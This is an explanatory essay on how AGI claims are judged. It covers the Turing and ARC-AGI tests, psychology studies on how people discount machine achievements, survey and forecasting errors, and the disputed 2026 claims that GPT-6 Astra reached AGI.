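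In September 2026, amid claims that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra amounted to AGI, the AGI Society, a research association, compared the model with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) starts from the fact that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra scored very high on several current benchmarks, but most of the older tests gave little basis for comparison.

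The comparison has no Astra result for either the imitation game or the Lovelace test and instead cites evidence from earlier GPT models. The same document includes a warning against crediting Astra with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because a different model found it. By that reasoning, GPT-4.5's success doesn't show that Astra would pass the imitation game either. Greater capability doesn't automatically make a model more convincing as a human, though Astra could probably pass if given a suitable character to play.

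The scores that AGI Society puts first all come from computer work, such as mathematics, programming and using software. They show that Astra can do many tasks that employers pay for, but Nilsson had in mind whole jobs, including manual ones. None of the scores involves a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, as the coffee test does, and Astra could not take that test without a body. The seven older proposals that AGI Society lists from a 2020 survey do not include Feigenbaum's test.

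Laboratories have little reason to run most of these tests. A program can mark a mathematics benchmark overnight, but the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet require 24 hours of interviews, and Nilsson's test would require placing machines in thousands of jobs. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

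### Why the Turing test lost its authority

The Turing test had lost most of its standing among specialists long before any machine passed it. John Searle rejected it in 1980, and a year later the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passed by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. In 2007 Legg and Hutter reported that almost no AI research aimed to pass the test, and that critics most often complained that it measured humanness. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* remarks that GPT-4.5's pass in 2025 "barely made the news" and treats this as an example of people raising the bar once a machine has cleared it. Some people no doubt did raise it, but anyone who repeated the earlier objections was applying an old standard.

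Turing's critics had also never agreed to the test, although they seemed to have. Jefferson and Polanyi said that a thinking machine would have to master language, but not that any machine that did so would be thinking. Turing treated the condition they considered necessary as sufficient. He could reasonably expect this to put pressure on them, because in 1949 nobody knew of anything that could converse well without thinking. But they had not promised to accept the result, and their successors were free to require more.

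Vague conditions further weakened the Turing test as a standard. A five-minute chat with a student and eight hours of interviews by each of three judges are both called a "Turing test", so two people who agreed in 2000 that passing it would prove intelligence may have meant very different achievements. One can accuse someone of redefining intelligence only if the earlier criterion was clear enough to tell whether a machine had met it.

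A published test also lets programmers aim at it, and they may find a trick that passes it without the ability it was meant to measure. To prevent this, the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggests in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* that the judges in his proposed "Turing-AGI Test" should design their own tasks and not reveal them beforehand. This makes special preparation harder, but the result then depends on how well the judges choose tasks, which was already a weakness of the imitation game.

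The Kurzweil–Kapor bet has the best chance of these tests of keeping its authority after a computer passes, because Kapor, a sceptic, helped to set the conditions and has something to lose. That authority is still limited, because Kapor will lose the bet if a computer passes by 2029, but the rules don't require him to say that the computer thinks.

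## Why people discount machine achievements

Suppose a computer passes the Turing test, winning Kurzweil his bet, and a sceptic still denies that it thinks. The sceptic may want thinking to remain unique to humans, or may have stopped being impressed after learning how the computer works. Passing may have required less than people assumed, in which case the sceptic is right to give it less weight. The sceptic's profession or employer may benefit if people think less of the machine. Or the sceptic may never have thought that passing would prove anything, and seems to have changed position only because other people had said it would.

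More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person, and only some of them imply that the person is mistaken. Psychologists have tested the wish to protect human uniqueness fairly directly and the loss of mystery less directly. Support for the others comes mostly from argument and history.

### Defending human uniqueness

Stanford social psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in reactions to AI when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. They noticed that people often sounded defensive about such milestones and pointed to what AI could not yet do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). According to social identity theory, people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. If people now treat AI as one of those groups, news of its progress should change their idea of what it means to be human.

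Santoro and Monin (2023) tested this in five studies with 5,111 participants. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and doing computations, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, slightly higher on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones.

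In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article about the AI revolution and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. The increase appeared again in later studies, which checked whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

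Santoro and Monin had also predicted that participants would lower their ratings of the shared attributes, but participants did not. Santoro told Simmons that even if humans are no longer the best at logic, participants "didn't say logic is less central to human nature".

Santoro and Monin called their result the "AI Effect", but it is not the one that Tesler and McCorduck described. To support the historical claim, the experiment would have needed to find lower ratings for abilities such as logic and computation, and it did not. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin compare their finding to the way pocket calculators made mental algebra irrelevant to showing true intelligence, but their ratings don't support the comparison. They also asked what is essential to being human, not what takes intelligence. Someone can think that love is essential to being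 human and also that a chess computer is highly intelligent.

The increase may occur simply because reading about AI makes people think about how they differ from machines, so those differences seem more important. It doesn't have to come from a wish to feel special.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), a Chinese team, got the result that Santoro and Monin had expected. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, they report three experiments with 920 people on agency, the capacity to think and act. In the first, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, some read that robots were still in their infancy, and some read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read that robots were advanced,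 5.01 among those who read nothing and 5.20 among those who read that robots were primitive.

Participants who had read about advanced robots gave ratings 0.46 standard deviations lower than those who had read nothing, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 68 per cent of the first group would fall below the second group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. In the second experiment, participants who read about advanced robots also agreed more strongly that the line between humans and machines was becoming blurred. This feeling statistically accounted for part of the drop in ratings, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true contribution could be close to zero.

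These results are hard to interpret because the scale compares humans with robots. A reader who has just learned that ChatGPT plans and communicates well may decide that these abilities are essential to robots too, and change their rating from 5 to 4 while still considering them just as essential to humans. Xu and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Santoro and Monin's because the earlier study used abilities that people had long shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds. This can only partly explain the difference, because the earlier list also included communicating and using language. The difference in scales seems at least as likely an explanation.

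### Machines that lower our opinion of people

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) found that a more humanlike machine can make people insist less on human uniqueness rather than more. Participants watched a video of the same two-legged robot either dancing or doing parkour (running and jumping over obstacles). The dancing robot seemed to have more of a mind. In a study of 195 people, those who saw it dance were then somewhat more willing to support poor treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsule rooms.

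In a second study, of 451 people, Kim and McGill directly measured how much participants saw other people as shallow, mechanical or lacking in self-restraint. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.32 after the dancing video and 2.99 after the parkour video. Kim and McGill think participants included the dancing robot in their idea of what a person is like, which lowered their view of people because the robot still seemed to have less of a mind than a human. When participants were also told that the robot had X-ray and infrared vision, the result reversed, to 2.83 after dancing and 3.16 after parkour. A robot with such powers was too unlike a person to be included, so participants contrasted people with it instead.

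The participants' sense of threat did not explain these results. Kim and McGill also found that the effect weakened when a machine had only cognitive abilities, so it probably had little to do with reactions to Deep Blue or the Logic Theorist. But it is evidence against a general tendency to respond to every impressive machine by rating humans more highly. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), provides similar evidence. After reading answers from a language model, participants gave higher ratings to their own abilities to act and feel, but considered these abilities less uniquely human.

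Better evidence of a defensive reaction comes from music. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes two experiments, with 50 and 372 listeners, in which people heard the same material credited to either an AI or a human. The AI label lowered their appreciation, especially among those who regarded creativity as uniquely human. Neither the quality of the performance nor an understanding of the mechanism can explain the difference, because the performance was identical and nobody had explained a mechanism. But appreciation isn't a judgment of intelligence, and preferring human work need not be defensive, since people also pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy without trying to defend humanity.

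### The line between people and animals

Discoveries about animals challenged the idea of human uniqueness long before computers did. The title of British anthropologist Kenneth Oakley's 1949 book, *Man the Tool-Maker*, states a common view of what set people apart. In 1960 Jane Goodall watched wild chimpanzees in what is now Tanzania strip the leaves from twigs and use them to fish termites out of a mound. Her mentor Louis Leakey replied that scientists would have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human. Few people accepted chimpanzees as human. Redefining tools would have discounted what the chimpanzees did, and redefining man would have changed the criterion.

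A wish to keep humans separate from other animals explains this reaction better than loss of mystery does. Nobody had worked out how a chimpanzee's brain lets it make a tool, so no mystery had been lost. However, a reasonable person might also have concluded that making simple tools takes less intelligence than Oakley's readers had supposed.

Monin told Simmons that people once contrasted themselves with animals by pointing to language, reason and logic. Machines now have those abilities, and the attributes people stress after reading about AI, such as desires and happiness, are closer to ones many would grant a dog. This shift would occur if people choose whatever separates them from their nearest rival, but also if they are just answering the question in front of them, since the traits that distinguish us from dogs differ from those that distinguish us from computers.

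USC Dornsife's *What It Means to Be Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* mentions that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without a brain, can solve mazes. Some biologists are willing to call this a kind of intelligence, but many people would conclude that a maze is a weaker test than it looked, even though slime mould does not threaten their pride. The same reasoning would lead them to discount chess as a test after Deep Blue, so discounting it does not by itself show that they felt threatened.

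### When the mechanism is no longer a mystery

Turing, Minsky and Weizenbaum all thought that a machine seems less intelligent once we know how it works. If they were right, people who know more about AI should be less impressed by it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies relevant to this prediction in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They measured literacy mostly with multiple-choice tests of how AI works and where people use it, and receptivity as willingness to use AI.

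Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. Among 234 American undergraduates, every ten extra correct answers on a 25-question AI literacy test went with a drop of half a point, on a five-point scale, in willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments. Lower literacy also went with greater receptivity to AI across 27 countries and in a sample of 1,006 people chosen to represent the United States. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company, all of them said they would aim AI products at customers with high AI literacy.

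A study of 1,000 people helps to explain why those who know more about AI are less receptive to it. Participants with higher knowledge scores found AI less magical and felt less awe at it, though they also judged it more capable and feared it less. Their weaker awe helped to account for their lower receptivity, but their view of AI's ability did not. In another study, people who knew more about AI were less keen on using it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but keener on using it for other tasks.

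This partly supports the old idea, since people who know more do tend to feel less wonder. But Minsky and Weizenbaum were talking about intelligence, and someone who finds a program less magical and more capable may not think it any less intelligent. Tully and colleagues also measured people's knowledge instead of teaching them, so something else about well-informed people might explain the pattern. In one study they tested whether general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology or desire for independence could explain it, and these made little difference.

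People can use a machine without understanding it. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it conscious, while experts overwhelmingly reject the idea. If familiarity were enough to remove the impression of a mind, heavy users should have been the most sceptical. However, people who already sense a mind in ChatGPT may also choose to use it more.

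Descriptions of a machine can change how people judge it, even when its behaviour stays the same. In *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions*, people watched short videos that presented language models in one of those three ways, and the companion videos led them to attribute more mental capacities to the models. This result is closer to the ELIZA effect than to the AI effect.

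The third experiment by Xu and colleagues shifted opinion in the opposite direction. All 330 participants read about advances in robots. Half then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency, and the other half that it was not, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different from ours. Those who read about different mechanisms were less inclined to say that the line between humans and machines was blurring, by 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. They also rated agency as slightly more essential to humans.

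Mentioning a mechanism thus seems to reassure people and give them less reason to downgrade the ability itself. This suggests that people can protect the same boundary by saying either "it only matches patterns" or "that never took intelligence anyway." But the passage also told readers what to conclude. A fairer test would describe the mechanism neutrally and let readers draw their own conclusions.

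Garry Kasparov is a counterexample to the simplest form of the idea that people discount a machine's achievement once they learn how it works. He knew in outline how both Deep Blue and AlphaZero worked but thought far more highly of AlphaZero, so his opinion depended on which mechanism he had learned about.

### Chess as a bad proxy

People who play chess well tend to do somewhat better than average on other mental tests. They can also see the board, follow a conversation and find their way home, but we know this because nearly all adults can, not because they play chess well. Tests of human intelligence are designed to find differences between people, so they leave out abilities that everybody has. When a machine takes such a test, we can't assume it has those abilities.

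The abilities that tests leave out turned out to be harder to build. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He reasoned that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, and that these skills feel effortless because they work so well. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and argued that we find it difficult because it is new to us, not because it is inherently difficult.

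Rodney Brooks said that early AI researchers took intelligence to be "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, symbolic integration and proving theorems. They did not think telling a chair from a coffee cup required intelligence, because four-year-olds can do it. Their choice of tasks made early progress look more general than it was.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox can predict which problems will be hard for AI. He thinks it describes what the AI community finds worth working on. Researchers have little to gain from tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the tasks they discuss may show a contrast between human and machine difficulty that a complete list would not. Even if he is right, the argument against using chess as a proxy for intelligence still holds, because it depends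 only on the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to what a machine must have to do it.

### How much should a victory count?

A little probability shows when it is reasonable to discount a victory. Imagine 1,000 machines, of which 100 have general intelligence and 900 are narrow. Before the match, the chance that any one of them is general is 10 per cent. Suppose that general machines beat the champion 90 per cent of the time, so that 90 of them win. The meaning of a win then depends on the narrow machines:

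- If narrow machines win 2 per cent of the time, 18 of them win. Of the 108 winners, 90 are general, so a win raises the probability from 10 to 83 per cent.
- If narrow machines win 90 per cent of the time, 810 of them win. Of the 900 winners, 90 are general, so the probability stays at 10 per cent.

Two people can therefore watch the same match, reason correctly and reach very different conclusions, because they differ on what narrow machines can do. In 1950 nobody knew how well a narrow machine could play chess. Someone who thought the two possibilities above equally likely would have given narrow machines a 46 per cent chance of winning on average, so a win would have raised their probability of general intelligence to only 18 per cent.

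Suppose that a machine wins and its designers show that it is narrow. A narrow winner is 45 times as likely if narrow machines usually win as if they seldom do, so even odds that chess is a poor test become 45 to 1, or 98 per cent. When the next machine wins, the same person should put the chance that it is general at barely more than 10 per cent. The person has learned from the first machine that chess is probably a poor test, but a spectator might accuse them of moving the goalposts, because the second win counted for almost nothing after the first had counted for something. Hofstadter changed his mind about chess in roughly this way.

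By the same arithmetic, it is inconsistent, and a sign of bias, to treat a machine's losses as evidence that it is narrow but its wins as no evidence that it is general, without learning anything in between. If both kinds of machine win 90 per cent of the time, 10 general and 90 narrow machines lose, so the probability that a losing machine is general is still 10 per cent. If narrow machines instead win only 2 per cent of the time, a loss lowers that probability to about 1 per cent, but a win raises it to 83 per cent. Hubert Dreyfus used the failures of chess programs in 1965 as evidence of the limits of computers, so he was committed to giving later successes some weight too.

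A win should also not make general intelligence seem less likely, unless narrow machines win more often than general ones. That can happen because a specialised machine may be better at its one task. This is a reason to be suspicious of perfect scores, but not of success itself.

None of this arithmetic helps with an objection like John Searle's, which allows machines with and without minds to win equally often.

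### Professions, companies and a contested word

Some sociologists have asked what people accomplish by calling a machine intelligent or unintelligent, setting aside whether they are right. In 1985 Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist of science, argued for a sociology of machines that would examine how people establish the difference between humans and machines, instead of taking it for granted. From this point of view, someone who says of a computer that "it only calculates" is both describing the computer and helping to separate it from humans.

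Professions draw lines too. Two years earlier, the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn had described boundary-work, in which scientists present their own activity as different from its rivals to win authority or resources, or to protect their independence. Several disputes over machines look like boundary-work. When researchers were arguing over what the field of AI should study, Minsky told Moses that a program built on expert knowledge wasn't AI. As companies with far more money were solving famous problems in mathematics, the Fields medallists said that the field's real goal was understanding.

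If people's interests drive such verdicts, the verdicts should change when the interests do, as IBM's description of Deep Blue seems to have done. But having an interest in a conclusion does not make it false. Mathematicians, for example, have a professional reason to value understanding, but they also know more than anyone else about what a proof can teach.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie offered another reason why such arguments do not end. He described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, which competent people keep disputing because they use the words to praise as well as to describe. Calling a country a democracy partly expresses approval of it, so people who value different things about democracy will keep disagreeing even when they agree on all the facts about the country.

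Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies this to intelligence and AGI. Both terms express approval, cover several abilities and change as new cases appear. The paper examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests this claim against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on a profile of human mental abilities, on how efficiently a system learns new skills, or on a graded scale of capability. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones scored every case alone, so another reader might score some differently, but the definitions clearly measure different things.

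The paper also points out that whoever defines AGI decides when people can say it has arrived, and such a declaration can affect company valuations and trigger regulation. A company may benefit from an early declaration in one negotiation and a late one in another.

Gallie's idea explains why people disagree, but not why their standards would move in one direction. If intelligence were merely a contested word, some people would respond to a machine's success by broadening the definition to include machines, while others would narrow it. Both have happened with the term "AGI". A steady drift against machines would need another cause, such as a wish to protect human uniqueness or a growing understanding of which tests were poor.

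### When nobody has changed their mind

Experts can seem to change their minds after a machine achievement when they have not, because different experts speak up before and after it. Suppose that 40 of 100 experts believe that winning at chess would prove a machine intelligent, and 60 do not. Before any machine can win, the 40 write most of the articles, because they are building the machines and need to explain why chess matters. The other 60 have little reason to write about an event that may never happen. After a machine wins, reporters ask for reactions, and the 60 explain why the win proves nothing. A historian who reads only the published articles will wrongly conclude that expert opinion reversed.

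The definition of intelligence can also shift as one generation replaces another. The people who read about Deep Blue in 1997 were mostly not those who had read Newell, Shaw and Simon call chess the core of human intellect in 1958. Younger readers who had grown up with chess programs may never have considered chess a sign of general intelligence, so they would have had no earlier opinion to abandon.

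The experiments on human uniqueness avoid this problem. Santoro and Monin compared people who had read about AI with people who had read about trees, so the difference cannot be explained by who chose to speak. But they measured reactions right after people read a short article, and did not follow anyone from making a prediction to judging the result years later.

### Telling the explanations apart

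A better experiment would begin by asking people to write down what success at some unfamiliar task would show. They would then watch a success and rate the performer's intelligence. Some would learn that the performer was a machine, others that it was an animal or an unusually gifted person. Next, some would read that the method works only on this task, and others that the same method had mastered many unrelated tasks. Everyone would then give a second rating. The explanations predict different results:

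| Explanation | Where ratings should fall |
|---|---|
| Defence of human uniqueness | For the machine and the animal but not the person, most of all among those who care about being unique |
| Loss of mystery | After either description of the method, for the person as well as the machine |
| Correction of a bad proxy | Only after the description of a method that works on one task; the other description should raise them |
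| Professional or commercial interest | Among those who would lose by giving a high rating, and less if they answer anonymously |
| Different people speaking before and after | Nowhere, if researchers follow the same individuals |

The results would probably be mixed, and they would not settle who was right. A person may deny that a machine is intelligent because the thought is unpleasant, and the machine may still be narrow. Whether the denial is mistaken depends on the machine and the test, not on the person's motive. But motive does affect how much weight the denial deserves from people who can't examine the machine themselves, because they learn nothing about it from someone who would have said the same about any machine.

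Old records can sometimes substitute for the experiment. The most useful ones contain both a standard and the same person's reason for it, as with Hofstadter's guess about what chess requires. If he had instead said that whatever beats the best human player is intelligent by definition, Deep Blue's narrowness would not have justified changing his mind.

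## What shifting standards do to measurement and forecasts

People can misjudge how far AI has come by discounting each achievement, which makes them see little progress and leaves them unprepared for more, or by trusting a bad proxy, which makes them expect too much too soon.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public record of well-known predictions, lists his forecast as missed. Hinton had treated reading scans as a proxy for a radiologist's whole job, which also includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. He later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

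Mathematics offers an example of the opposite mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, recalls giving AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so he discounted the models' success on known problems as evidence that they could produce new insights. His doubt was reasonable, but it led him to underestimate how close the models were to solving such a problem. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such progress in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

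### One survey, two dates

Forecasts of human-level AI also depend on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A further question, which 774 researchers answered, was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

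| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 per cent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50 per cent chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The forecast date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because respondents were told in both questions to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), nevertheless describes the later date as requiring economic deployment, which shows that even specialists can mistake what a forecast is about.

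Sandkühler and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and named another that they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have contributed to the gap by making the obstacles to automation more vivid. The job they named was most often in computing or mathematics, their own line of work. They may know its difficulties best, or they may find it hard to imagine a machine replacing them.

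Other details of the wording also affected the forecasts. When the researchers had to name the year by which AI would have a 50 per cent chance of human-level performance at every task, their combined answer was 17 years away. When they had to give the probability for particular years instead, the 50 per cent point was 34 years away. They also gave AI a 50 per cent chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, 27 years away and three years after the date they forecast for machines outperforming people at everything.

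Someone who read 2047 in one article and 2116 in a later one would think that experts had lost confidence in AI, when the dates came from different questions and nobody had changed their mind. Comparing answers to the same question avoids this mistake. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the answers about tasks and occupations and reported a range instead of a single year, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The range describes the uncertainty better, though averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't reconcile them.

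Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Scoring the forecasts

Todd compared forecasts made over about 18 months with what happened. Many came from a forecasting panel that he joined in August 2025. He found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, especially the public and superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting world events). AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

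| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
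| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were already higher than most. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

AI Forecast Ledger, a website that collects "the loudest public predictions", had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed, each because AI had advanced more slowly than predicted. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These results seem to contradict Todd, but the loudest predictions are likely to be bold, and Todd relied mainly on panels and surveys. Todd also suggests that people would have done well to read a company leader's "in six months" as six to eighteen months.

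Discounting probably explains only a small part of the misses Todd found. Someone who thinks FrontierMath scores are no evidence of intelligence can still predict them, and customers can pay for a product without believing it thinks. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, yet he still expected slower progress than occurred.

He gives two other reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether that would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also misread the growth curves. Suppose a score starts at 2 per cent and doubles every six months. It reaches 4 per cent after six months and 64 per cent after thirty. Someone who saw the first rise and expected two more points every six months would predict only 12 per cent. People can make this mistake however they define intelligence.

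Discounting may still have had an indirect effect, because a person who regards past successes as tricks has less reason to expect more of them. Todd's 7 per cent forecast shows how that can happen. Experts' forecasts were also furthest off in mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent to the December 2024 survey in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem in about 2054. But nobody asked those researchers what they thought earlier successes had shown, so we cannot tell how many were discounting them.

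The pattern began well before the period Todd examined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two forecasting contests, in 2021 and 2023, in which forecasters underestimated scores on standard benchmarks. In the first, they expected the best model to solve about 13 per cent of a set of school competition problems by mid-2022, but it solved about 50 per cent. Knowledge of the field has not reliably prevented this error. AI experts did even worse than the other forecasters in the 2023 contest, although Todd found that they did better than superforecasters.

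### Three versions of ARC-AGI

A benchmark stops being useful once the best systems all score near the maximum, because it no longer distinguishes them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years, and that test questions also leak into models' training data. Researchers then write a harder test. This redefines intelligence only if the new test's designers had said that passing the old one would be enough, though it can look like moving the goalposts even when they hadn't. Similarly, a teacher may set a harder exam because the whole class got full marks, without implying that the class learned nothing.

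The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a good case because their creator, the AI researcher François Chollet, defined intelligence at the start. His 2019 definition was how efficiently a system acquires skills at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, even superhuman chess shows little intelligence if the program needed millions of practice games.

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to detect programs that rely on memorised patterns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5 per cent in 2024. A few months later OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent, and 88 per cent when it used far more computing power.

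ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, was harder for programs that succeed by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Its puzzles combine several rules or make a rule depend on context, and the organisers report each solution's cost as well as the score. People find the puzzles manageable, but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private set, according to Aguilera Briones.

In both these versions, the solver knows there is a rule to find. ARC-AGI-3 instead places the system in small game worlds without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

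ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026 that Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) gives 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

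ARC Prize published a second score for Astra, 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The harness used for the second score also preserved Astra's internal reasoning between requests. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness and adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

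Constantin's headline goes a little too far. The harness preserved Astra's earlier reasoning but did not solve the games, and nobody would test a person by wiping most of their memory after every move. But 62.7 per cent is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models, because the standard harness works with any company's model. Changes in test conditions can alter what a benchmark score means, even when the benchmark's name and puzzles stay the same.

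ARC Prize cautioned that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI. Chollet had said the same about the first version in December 2024, when o3 did well on it. He wrote then that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under that criterion, tests are meant to be replaced once they are beaten. According to Pixel Magazine, he responded to Astra's result by saying that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought his forecast for AGI forward.

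### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. They wrote that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that one machine match the best human expert in every field, but a weaker one to someone who asks why a machine that can explain physics cannot do some jobs that most people learn in a few weeks.

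The claims in September came from companies. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history that people could judge only in retrospect, rather than a report that Astra had passed a test. But Brockman also told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

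OpenAI's charter already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra's results do not establish that it meets this definition. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Brockman should have either given more evidence that Astra meets the definition or said that he was using an easier one.

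In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and its success on ARC-AGI-3 great, but denies that this proves AGI. He expects the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Marcus could also point to a standard he had helped set before Astra. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Several of the tasks are within reach of a capable person, such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Three are not: writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. A system has to succeed at one or more of these three to reach eight.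 Almost no human could pass, so the list is a demanding test of human-level AI.

### Who gains from a lower standard

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the organisations trying to build it. Their clearest example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. That figure is easier to check than most definitions, but it doesn't measure what a system can do, since a narrow product could earn $100 billion and a machine with every human ability would earn nothing if its owners gave it away.

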